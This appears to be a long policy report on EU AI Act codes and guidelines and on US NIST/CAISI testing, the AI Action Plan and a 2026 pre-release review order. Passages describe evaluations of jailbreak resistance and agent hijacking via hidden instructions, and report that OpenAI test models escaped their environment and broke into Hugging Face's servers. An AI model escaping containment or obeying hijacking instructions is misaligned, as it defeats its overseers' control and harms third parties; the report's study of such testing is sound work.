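Meta argued that the code went beyond the AI Act and put Europe on "the wrong path". According to its text, the code creates no new obligations. xAI accused the other chapters of "overreach", according to TechInformed, which also noted that no Chinese company had signed. All of these companies still have to comply with the Act, but those that have not signed the code must justify their own methods of compliance.

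Who signed the code matters more than how many did, because the safety chapter is irrelevant to most small developers. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which do much of the most advanced work in the United States. The largest gap is among developers that let people download their models, including Meta at the time and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

The effect of the signatures is harder to determine. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, about two months after the code named it one of the four risks. The timing suggests some influence, although Google had been studying the subject for years. xAI published a risk management framework in August 2025, but it had released a draft in February, before the code was final. California's law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks took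 effect in January 2026, so it may explain some later changes.

The code limits what outsiders can learn. Companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the AI Office, but they need to publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Signatories also meet in a task force, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the code consistently. A company could therefore have changed its tests at the Office's request without the public knowing.

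### The missing high-risk guidelines

Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* notes that the high-risk guidelines affect far more organisations than the general-purpose code. The guidelines are meant to help a company decide whether the Act's strictest requirements apply to its product.

The AI Act lists recruitment among its high-risk uses, but it exempts a system that poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs into a common layout might be exempt, but software that scores applicants would not be, because the Act always treats a listed system as high-risk if it profiles people. A tool that sorts CVs into folders for a recruiter to read could be exempt or high-risk, depending on how it sorts them.

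The Act required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026. Andrews reports in *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* that the Commission missed that date and said it was still working through months of feedback. It planned to release a draft by the end of February, and press reports suggested adoption in March or April. It then postponed the draft again, giving the same reason.

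Feedback only partly explains the delay. According to Digital Policy Alert, the Commission's first consultation on the subject ran from 6 June to 18 July 2025, so officials had had the replies for more than six months when the guidelines were due. In the meantime, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, which would postpone the high-risk duties and simplify the definition of a high-risk use. Officials therefore had less reason to quickly publish guidance on rules they were trying to change.

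Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act in the European Parliament, told Andrews that the delay gave the impression that the Commission cared more about the Omnibus than about its existing obligations. Caroli also noted that the date for the guidelines had been in the law from the start. Renate Nikolay, a senior Commission official, argued that the Omnibus would allow time to finish the guidelines and standards, and so give companies legal certainty.

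Both arguments have some force. Companies did need more time, but partly because the Commission was late. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the missing guidance helped speed the Omnibus through, and that more than 110 European businesses had lobbied for a two-year pause. The trade group Chamber of Progress said policymakers should give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves".

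The draft appeared on 19 May 2026, 106 days late. If the original start date had stood, companies would have had 75 days to apply an unfinished text. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) has three parts, which cover general principles, AI in products that other safety laws regulate, and the listed uses such as hiring and policing. It gives non-exhaustive examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

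The draft guidelines may surprise companies that had already decided whether their systems are high-risk. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) finds that the draft interprets the test for regulated products broadly, and that the exemption for listed uses may be narrower than many providers expect. Providers that use the exemption also have to document their assessment and enter the system in a public database, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) by Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

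The Commission extended the deadline for comments from 23 June to 23 July. EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption. If the Commission meets that target, companies will have about eleven months with the final text before the duties for listed uses begin. Until the Commission adopts the guidelines, companies can classify their systems using the draft, but it may change. A company that wrongly classifies a system as low-risk could face penalties, and one that is too cautious could pay for unnecessary compliance work.

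### The marking code and its three versions

Article 50 of the Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated. Organisations that use AI must disclose deepfakes and some published text. The Act encouraged a code of practice on these duties but set no date for it, so the practical deadline was 2 August 2026, when the duties began.

Six independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, with more than 187 participants, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Work started in September 2025. The first draft came out on 17 December and the second in March 2026, with comments due by the end of that month. The Commission published the final code on 10 June, 53 days before the duties applied.

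The drafts differed mainly in how many marks a generator must add. According to Freshfields, the experts asked for several layers of marking in the first draft but didn't define the details. The final code requires at least two layers wherever no single technique is good enough. It makes exceptions for plain text, which can't carry metadata, and for AI built into closed physical products. The experts also separated mandatory measures from optional ones and softened some obligations.

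Companies still lacked the Commission's separate guidelines on which systems and content the duties cover. The Commission published them on 20 July, only 13 days before the start date, according to *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores* (Piñeiro, 2026). The Omnibus eased this problem for generators already on the market by giving them until 2 December to add machine-readable marks. The extension did not apply to new generators or to the rules on visible labels.

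### What a generator has to add

Wilson Sonsini's *EU Commission Publishes AI Transparency Code of Practice* (2026) sets out the technical requirements. A generator that makes the realistic picture of a flooded hospital from the earlier sections must record in the metadata that AI made it, with a digital signature and a time stamp, and embed an invisible watermark.

The company must also let people check the picture, usually free of charge, and must not keep what they submit. A newspaper editor who receives the picture could upload it to the company's detector, but would first have to guess which company's generator had made it. Signatories therefore have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection work with other companies' systems. They could use a standard interface, a public signal in the content that points to the right detector, or a shared detection service.

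Text is the weakest part of the scheme. The code exempts texts under 200 tokens from watermarking, and plain text has no metadata, so a chatbot's 150-token answer can circulate without any mark unless the company chooses to keep a log or fingerprint of it. The exemption is reasonable because watermarks in very short texts are unreliable, but it applies to many social media posts and product reviews.

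If a newspaper published the hospital picture, it would have to add a label that readers can see without clicking, either the EU's new icon or its own label with the letters "AI". A private individual who posted the picture for fun would not have to label it, because the Act does not cover personal, non-professional use. China's rules require every user to declare AI-generated content.

China's standard is also more exact about label size, while Europe's code is more demanding about hidden marks, since China makes both watermarks and signatures optional. But the European code calls for "low" error rates under cropping, compression and deliberate attacks, apparently without giving a figure, so two companies could meet the requirement in their own tests with very different watermarks. In July 2026, experts quoted in Euronews' *The EU is forcing tech companies to label deepfakes. Will it work?*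 (2026) warned that technical gaps and the lack of common standards could undermine enforcement.

### Who signed the marking code

The number of signatories grew from about 190 at the end of July to 266 by 18 November, according to the European Commission's *Strong backing for Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026). Of these, 103 had signed the section on marking and 219 the section on visible labels, so 56 had signed both.

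The total number of signatories is a poor guide to how much AI content will carry a mark. The marking section is also open to companies that sell watermarks or detectors, and its signatories include Lufthansa and the provincial council of Barcelona. The signatures of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI matter much more. Amazon and xAI, which both signed at least part of the general-purpose code, were not on the list in November, and neither were Adobe and the image generator Midjourney. These companies may still mark their content, but national authorities will have to assess their methods individually.

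Meta signed the marking code a year after refusing to sign the general-purpose code. In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026) linked the decision to labelling work Meta had been doing since February 2024, and warned that too many different labels could overwhelm people. The marking code probably required less change from Meta than the general-purpose code's safety and copyright chapters would have.

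It is too early to judge whether signatories are keeping their promises, because the grace period for existing generators has only just ended and the deadline for compatible detection has not arrived. Outside researchers could soon gather better evidence than the list of signatories by generating pictures with each signatory's tools, uploading them to social networks, and counting how many the companies' own detectors still recognise.

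### Did companies have too much influence?

Corporate Europe Observatory, which brought the Ombudsman complaint, and the German campaign group LobbyControl argued in April 2025 that model developers had privileged access to the drafting of the general-purpose code. Developers could attend their own workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings. The two groups said this had weakened the code.

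The AI Office justified the workshops by saying that developers were the main companies the code addressed, and it promised to share minutes with the other participants. Developers know details that outsiders lack, such as how long a test takes or which safeguards slow a model down. But they also benefit if a test is cheap, and a civil society group reading the minutes afterwards can't correct a misleading claim during the meeting.

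The result doesn't settle the argument. Meta's refusal and xAI's complaint suggest that developers did not get everything they wanted. But the code lets each company set its own risk tiers and decide whether dangers beyond the four named risks, such as large-scale discrimination, count as systemic.

The marking code raised a similar conflict of interest, because developers of marking and detection techniques helped draft a document that requires other companies to use such techniques. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on AI-generated content* shows that civil society organisations and academics also took part. Some of the softening that Freshfields describes, such as the exception for text that can't hold metadata, has a clear technical reason.

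The drafting of both codes was more open than the work of JTC 21, whose drafts and minutes the Commission has allowed to remain confidential. The chairs published every draft, so anyone can see which requirements became weaker between versions, although the drafts don't show who asked for each change.

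## Undated tasks from the 2025 US AI Action Plan

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025 gave federal agencies many tasks but almost no deadlines. NIST and its testing centre, CAISI, moved quickly on the task of testing a Chinese model and reporting the results. They have been slower to write guidance, and much of what they have published is still in draft.

The Wilson Center's audit, *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), counts 103 recommendations in the plan. Executive Gov's *NIST's CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* reports that CAISI put its own share at 17 tasks. The plan's text, copied in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), names CAISI in 17 actions, although one appears twice in the same words. Only one of the 17 has a schedule, which calls for CAISI to hold meetings on AI evaluation at least twice a year.

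White House officials expected agencies to carry out the plan within six to twelve months, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders* (2025). That would have meant by July 2026 at the latest. This expectation was weaker than a deadline, but the administration seems to have given no other timetable for the plan as a whole.

### The tasks and their results

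The table covers the tasks for NIST and CAISI that concern safety or security.

| Task in the plan | Public result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluate Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points | Findings on DeepSeek's models |
| Evaluate rival countries' AI for capabilities and security flaws | Evaluations of DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models |
| Evaluate the most advanced models for national security risks, and maintain the tests | Agreements with developers and a task force of federal agencies, but few published results |
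| Publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations | AI 800-2, still a draft when last confirmed |
| Hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year | Public webinars in March and April 2026 |
| Help American developers protect their AI from attackers and insiders | Work with developers; guidelines against copying models announced but apparently unpublished |
| Create technical standards for high-security AI data centres | SP 800-239, an initial draft |
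| Include AI in standards and practices for incident response | A workshop report (IR 8621) and a set of key practices |
| Consider a guideline and benchmark for detecting deepfakes in evidence | Benchmark in preparation |
| Revise the AI Risk Management Framework | No public draft |
| Recruit leading AI researchers | Public call for experts in December 2025 |

CAISI also had a supporting role in tasks that other agencies led, including a research programme on understanding and controlling AI systems, a student hackathon, a centre for sharing information about threats, and an assurance standard for the intelligence agencies. It does not appear to have published anything on any of these tasks.

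In a presentation on 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) matched its work to the plan's tasks, but some of the matches are loose. NIST listed a series of public webinars under the task of holding meetings for federal agencies and researchers to share what they had learned about evaluation, but the March webinar was about international standards. It also listed advice on securing AI systems under the task of helping agencies evaluate them. When a task has no date and no description of the finished product, an agency can count almost any related work as progress.

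### How far behind is DeepSeek?

CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, on 30 September 2025, 69 days after the plan. It reported that the company's models had security weaknesses and also that they advanced Communist Party narratives. CAISI later evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. NIST called the model the most capable from China at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1.

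In an evaluation published on 1 May 2026, CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models.

CAISI combined the results using item response theory, a technique from exam statistics. It treats each AI model as a student and each task as an exam question, then estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together. A model with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a function that converts any number into a probability. If ability and difficulty are equal, the model has a 50 per cent chance of success.

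CAISI reports ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds are about 14 times as high (10^(460/400)). On a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics benchmarks, but it scored 44 per cent to GPT-5.5's 78 per cent on PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI built PortBench and has kept it private.

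There are good reasons to prefer CAISI's estimate. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and DeepSeek had an interest in choosing flattering ones. But outsiders can't repeat a private test, and the "eight months" figure also depends on CAISI weighting the five fields equally. A company that wanted a model only for mathematics would find almost no gap.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers security as well as ability. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and published it on 17 July. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and similar in overall ability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. It found that the model's hacking ability was similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6,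 which was only four months older.

One of the hacking tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can. GLM-5.2 achieved 21 per cent of the possible results, compared with 57 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

GLM-5.2's safeguards depended heavily on how a request was worded. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting past safeguards. But it refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks, which involve building attacks without any stated criminal purpose. It also answered a larger number of sensitive biology questions than the American models did.

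CAISI also tested for "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an AI agent reads. None of 31 public attacks worked on GLM-5.2. Against attacks that CAISI's software developed for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American models. But anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can remove its safeguards, as with other open-weight models.

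CAISI tested Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, with Britain's AI Security Institute. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the model launched and four days before Moonshot was due to release its weights. The timing matters because a warning is most useful before anyone can download a model.

In the main test, Kimi K3 had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so it can succeed, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies best to small, poorly protected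 companies.

Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's institute, in a separate study, found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models narrowed during 2026. This fits CAISI's results for GLM-5.2, but the two institutes work together closely, so their findings are not fully independent.

None of the three 2026 evaluations described here reports a test for censorship or political talking points, even though the plan made such testing a separate task. CAISI seems to have focused on capabilities and security instead.

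### The pause in publication

CAISI's public reporting was uncertain in the summer of 2026. On 9 June the Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model reviews while agencies carried out the President's June order on testing. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a White House dispute over who should review powerful models and how much the public should see.

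In a letter dated 26 June 2026, Senator Ted Budd asked the administration to let CAISI keep publishing where possible (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers and that CAISI had warned American businesses about flaws in DeepSeek's models.

The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared 38 days after the newspaper's report, so any pause either was short or did not cover Chinese models. The model evaluations CAISI has published since the plan all seem to focus on Chinese models, with American ones included for comparison. The GLM-5.2 assessment describes in some detail how the model responds to dangerous requests, but CAISI has not published equivalent reports devoted to the leading American models.

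The centre also lost its director, Chris Fall, that month. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported his resignation on 20 July, between the GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 reports. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head. Fall had taken over in April, after Collin Burns reportedly left under pressure four days into the job, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

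### Agents, security and incidents

NIST and CAISI also worked on advice for people who build, run and protect AI systems. Their main results include several kinds of document and one ongoing programme.

| Work | Date | Last confirmed status |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | 16 December 2025 | Preliminary draft |
| Control overlays for AI systems | January 2026 | Draft outline |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | 17 February 2026 | Continuing programme |
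| Monitoring after deployment (AI 800-4) | By 27 March 2026 | Published report |
| Incident management (IR 8621) | 2 November 2026 | Final workshop report |
| Taxonomy of attacks (SP 2400-102) | 9 November 2026 | Initial public draft |

*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. It has three parts: securing an organisation's own AI, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a power grid that uses AI to balance loads, which falls under the first part. NIST took comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026 to inform an initial public draft, so it had at least two more versions to write before the profile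 was final.

The control overlays are more practical. NIST has a large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and an overlay adapts some of them to a particular kind of system. For example, the catalogue includes the principle of least privilege, which limits each user to the access a job requires. An overlay for an AI agent that answers customers' emails could specify that the agent may read orders but not issue refunds. NIST had published only an outline of the overlays by March 2026.

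*New NIST Initiative Aims to Promote Secure, Interoperable Agentic AI Systems* (Collins, 2026) lists three priorities for the AI Agent Standards Initiative: industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. A concept paper on identity and authorisation addresses how a system can tell which agent is acting and what it is allowed to do. If an AI agent books a flight, for example, the airline needs to know whose agent it is and whether the customer approved the purchase.

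CAISI also asked the public how to limit and monitor an agent's access to other systems, and received about 400 replies. NIST promised research and guidance "in the coming months" but set no date for any particular standard.

AI 800-4 covers monitoring AI systems after release. A hospital's chatbot might pass every test and then give worse answers when its supplier updates the model or patients start asking about a new drug. According to NIST, the report draws on workshops and a research review to describe current practices and difficulties. It should help the hospital understand the problem, but it doesn't provide a monitoring procedure with fixed checks and alarm levels.

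NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (IR 8621, 2026) is a final document, but it mainly records a discussion at a 14 May meeting attended by more than 400 people. It covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse and malfunctions. The future work it identifies includes an update to SP 800-61, NIST's guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents, last revised in 2025.

Some talks at the workshop were more specific. Saul (2026), who runs an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, advised companies to prepare a "containment decision tree" that shows which parts of a system staff can isolate without stopping the service, and what would happen if they did nothing. For example, a bank could decide in advance to cut its AI agent's access to payments but let it keep answering questions. Another presentation, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response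 for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), distinguishes continuous sharing of safety information from formal incident reports to a government.

CAISI's successor, CAISSI, has since published key practices for responding to incidents while a company is training or evaluating a model. These come closer to completing the plan's task than a workshop report does, because they are advice for developers.

SP 2400-102 gives security specialists a common vocabulary for attacks and defences. It sorts attacks by the type of machine learning, the stage at which they happen, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge (NIST, 2026). A security team could use these categories to choose different defences for data poisoning, which happens during training, and agent hijacking, which happens once an agent is in use. The new edition concentrates on agents and adds an index of attacks against them. Comments are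 due by 18 December 2026.

### NIST's own target dates

In the March presentation, NIST set itself a target of September 2026 for releasing a first kit for testing deepfake detectors, with tools, data and a benchmark. It does not appear to have released the kit by early December. NIST also listed two sets of guidelines as "upcoming", one on agent security and another on preventing distillation, in which a company trains its model on the answers of a competitor's model. Neither appears among CAISI's announcements, although the attack taxonomy covers some of the same topics as the agent guidelines.

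The work on data centres went more as planned. NIST had said it would look for gaps in existing security standards and then draft a baseline. By late August it had released SP 800-239, which analyses threats and gaps in AI data centres and makes basic recommendations. However, this is an initial draft, and the Action Plan called for standards.

By 5 December 2026, 500 days after the plan's release, the texts finished under it were mainly reports on tests, workshops and current practice. By contrast, NIST had finished its guidance on generative AI and secure software within the 270 days allowed by the 2023 order. This comparison slightly overstates the effect of the earlier deadline, because both of those 2024 documents extended frameworks that NIST had already written. But a deadline also gives an agency a reason to stop collecting comments and settle the text, and the plan set none for these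 tasks.

### The Wilson Center's audit

The Wilson Center checked all 103 recommendations against the public record as of 27 August 2026. It found that the administration had completed seven and partly implemented 54. Work was in progress on nine, and the other 33 were "not publicly verifiable". The completed and partly implemented recommendations make up 59 per cent of the total, which supports the audit's conclusion that most recommendations had made progress.

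The audit counts a recommendation as complete when an agency has produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new programme, regardless of whether the output achieved anything. The article describes its method only briefly and does not define the boundary between partial implementation and work in progress, so another auditor might divide those 63 recommendations differently. The 33 unverifiable ones may include finished work that is secret, particularly in intelligence and biosecurity.

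The audit found the most progress on recommendations that an agency could satisfy by issuing an "administrative artifact", and less on those that depended on construction, new funding or agreement with companies and foreign governments. For example, the Department of Energy had selected sites for data centres, but the audit found no completed centre that it could credit to the plan. This criticism is more credible because the Wilson Center broadly supports the plan and praises the administration's progress.

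NIST should do well by this measure because it mainly produces documents. But the measure counts both preliminary drafts and finished standards as activity, and the difference matters a great deal to a company deciding what to build.

### Agreements with developers and government purchasing

Developers have given CAISI substantial access, though the arrangement is voluntary. By March 2026 it had memoranda of understanding with leading AI companies, Britain's institute and the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the federal government's purchasing. According to NIST's presentation, such agreements can include access to models before and after release, confidential discussion of test results, and permission to attack a model in ways its terms of service would normally forbid. CAISI expanded its agreements with developers in May. It also works with outside evaluators,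 including METR and RAND.

CAISI's testing had the clearest known effect on a product. In September 2025 OpenAI said that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a system that can use websites for its user, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. Such fixes are the strongest kind of evidence of uptake, but OpenAI had agreed to this testing in August 2024, eleven months before the Action Plan, so little of the effect can be attributed to the plan. Other fixes may have stayed confidential.

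There is much less evidence on the new documents. Companies have commented on drafts and spoken at workshops, but none appears to have said publicly that it changed a product because of the Cyber AI Profile, AI 800-4 or IR 8621.

Government purchasing could give CAISI's evaluations more influence. Under its agreement with GSA, CAISI is to help evaluate AI at the purchasing stage for USAi, a service that gives federal agencies access to commercial AI systems. A model that did badly in tests of agent hijacking could then lose government customers, which would give its developer a commercial reason to improve it.

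The Wilson Center found no public record of how agencies use the evaluations in purchasing or other decisions, and suggests that confusion in the AI industry about the relevance of benchmarks may be the reason. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that GSA and three other agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases.

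## The 2026 US framework for testing frontier models before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set a deadline, unlike the Action Plan. It gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for testing the most capable models before release. The White House said on 3 August that the framework was finished, but it has not published the text. The framework was therefore probably on time, but outsiders can say little about its quality.

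### Who leads the work

Trump had rejected an earlier draft of the order on 21 May over concerns that it "could dull America's edge on AI technology". According to The Next Web, that draft proposed a mandatory 90-day review and gave the government formal authority to evaluate frontier models. The signed version made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days.

Under the final text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), three departments lead the work: the Treasury, the Defense Department through the National Security Agency (NSA), and Homeland Security through its cybersecurity agency, CISA. They must consult the National Cyber Director at the White House, the President's science adviser and NIST, which wrote most of the earlier federal guidance on AI testing but is only an adviser here.

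NIST has even less say over the main technical decision, which is how capable a model must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting the cyber director, the science adviser, CISA and defence officials. The order does not include NIST among those consulted.

The division of work may have been looser in practice. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026) reported that the White House had put no single department or official in charge, and that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick were leading the work together. The order, however, gives the Commerce Department only an advisory role.

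### The 30-day window

The order defines a covered frontier model as one whose "advanced cyber capabilities" reach the NSA's threshold. The tests and the threshold are classified, but agencies can share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". A developer may therefore have to ask the government whether its model is covered.

Suppose a company plans to release a new model to selected partners on 1 October and to the public on 15 October. If the government decides the model is covered, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before the partners receive it, starting as early as 1 September. The company and the government choose these "trusted partners" together, and might include a bank or a power company that could use the model to find weaknesses in its own systems before criminals do.

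Under the order, the window ends when the first trusted partners get the model, though news reports often describe it as the 30 days before public release. Ashgrove's public launch would come 44 days after the government's access began.

The order calls for rules to protect the company's secrets and prevent theft of the model. It sets no penalty for companies that decline to take part, and it states that the section does not authorise mandatory licensing. It also doesn't specify what should happen if officials find a serious danger, so nothing in the order itself would stop Ashgrove from releasing the model anyway. The Congressional Research Service also noted that major developers might not take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

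### Finished on time, then withheld

An unnamed White House official told reporters that the framework "was complete by the deadline", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Better evidence came from a later lawsuit, in which the government listed a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, one day before the deadline.

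It is reasonable to record the framework as on time, because a framework can be complete and still change later, but there is some doubt about how final this version was. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) described companies reviewing a "current draft" on 4 August and discussing a further event.

The official's statement covered only the voluntary framework. The government does not appear to have confirmed that the classified tests and threshold were also ready by 1 August, so it is unclear whether agencies met the deadline for them.

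The order had also given the Treasury 30 days, until 2 July, to form a clearinghouse for information on software vulnerabilities. The White House announced it under the name GOLD EAGLE on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The White House said the clearinghouse was already receiving reports, so work may have started on time.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework before the deadline. They and other companies had not seen the final details before the White House meeting on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia also attended, and Forlini reported that several smaller companies did too. However, according to a source in Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed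 the framework.

Officials told the companies that they would not publish the framework but would hold a public event about it later in August, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what remained unknown. It does not appear to have been published since.

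### What has leaked

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on the 4 August meeting. They told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".

This definition differs from the one in the order, which depends on hacking ability and makes no exception for open models. The phrase "national security risks" could extend the review to other dangers, such as help with biological weapons, but the leaks don't show whether it does.

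During the review, the government would keep the model in a high-security environment and log everyone who used it. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan took "employees" to mean the developer's staff, who might then have to stop using their new model for up to a month. If the word refers to government employees, the limit is an ordinary precaution against theft.

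Officials asked for models that were as close to release as possible. Tests on an early version may not apply to the finished product, but testing this late leaves out the months when a company uses a model internally. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI researchers traced the problem back to early May, according to Nolan. A review limited to the last few weeks before release could come too late to prevent an incident like that.

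The leaks contain no test tasks, scores or pass marks. The classified benchmark could be more exact than anything NIST has published if it specifies how many attempts a model gets, which tools it can use and what result makes it "covered". It could also be a loose set of exercises that officials interpret case by case. The framework's length of seven pages doesn't show which, because the technical content may be in separate classified documents.

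### The lawsuit

Critics from both parties called for the framework's publication. Five Democratic senators wrote to the White House before the August meeting to ask what standards it used to evaluate models. In September more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked in a letter for the framework's release, Semafor reported. Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy & Technology led the letter.

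The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the text from four agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. The Office of the National Cyber Director replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources", according to a court declaration from Protect Democracy (2026).

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 September, asked a federal court to speed up the process. The group argued that the records would lose their value within weeks because companies release new models so often. It wanted the framework's text, the names of participants, the terms on which they take part and the process for deciding who gets access, but not the classified tests or threshold.

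The first release, in mid-September, was 132 pages long and almost entirely redacted. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in the release beyond the names of two officials involved in the discussions. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four categories of records, including the framework itself and the documents naming trusted partners.

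On 30 October the government refused to release any of the records it had found in those categories. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the index that came with the refusal.

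| Record | Length | Date | Main reasons for withholding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | 7 pages | 31 July 2026 | National security, a cybersecurity information law, internal deliberations or legal privilege |
| Draft executive order, with discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | 24 May 2026 | Internal deliberations or legal privilege |
| 28 messages to AI companies about trusted partners | 46 pages | 25 June to 17 September 2026 | National security, the same information law, confidential business information |

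The national security exemption applies only to properly classified information, which is hard to reconcile with what a White House official told reporters on 3 August. Asked about the framework, the official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Either the government later classified at least part of the framework, or the official's description was wrong.

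The exemption for deliberations also seems less likely to cover the framework than the draft order. It normally protects advice given before a decision, and courts have generally been less willing to apply it to rules that an agency has adopted. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told the Daily Signal that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records" (*Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, 2026). The government may still win on another ground. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by 6 November, and none appears to have been issued by early December.

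### Effects on model releases

The government had already changed two major releases before it finished the framework.

| Model | What the government did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Imposed export controls on 12 June | Anthropic suspended access worldwide within 90 minutes; the government lifted the controls on 30 June |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Asked OpenAI to limit the launch on 26 June | Broad release on 9 July, 13 days later |
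| Google's 3.5 Flash Cyber | Received access before release | No reported delay |

Forlini reported that the government worked with Anthropic to strengthen its models' security before they returned. That change came from export controls, not the voluntary framework. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal testing process or agreed threshold. A report from Amazon about a way around the safeguards apparently prompted the decision.

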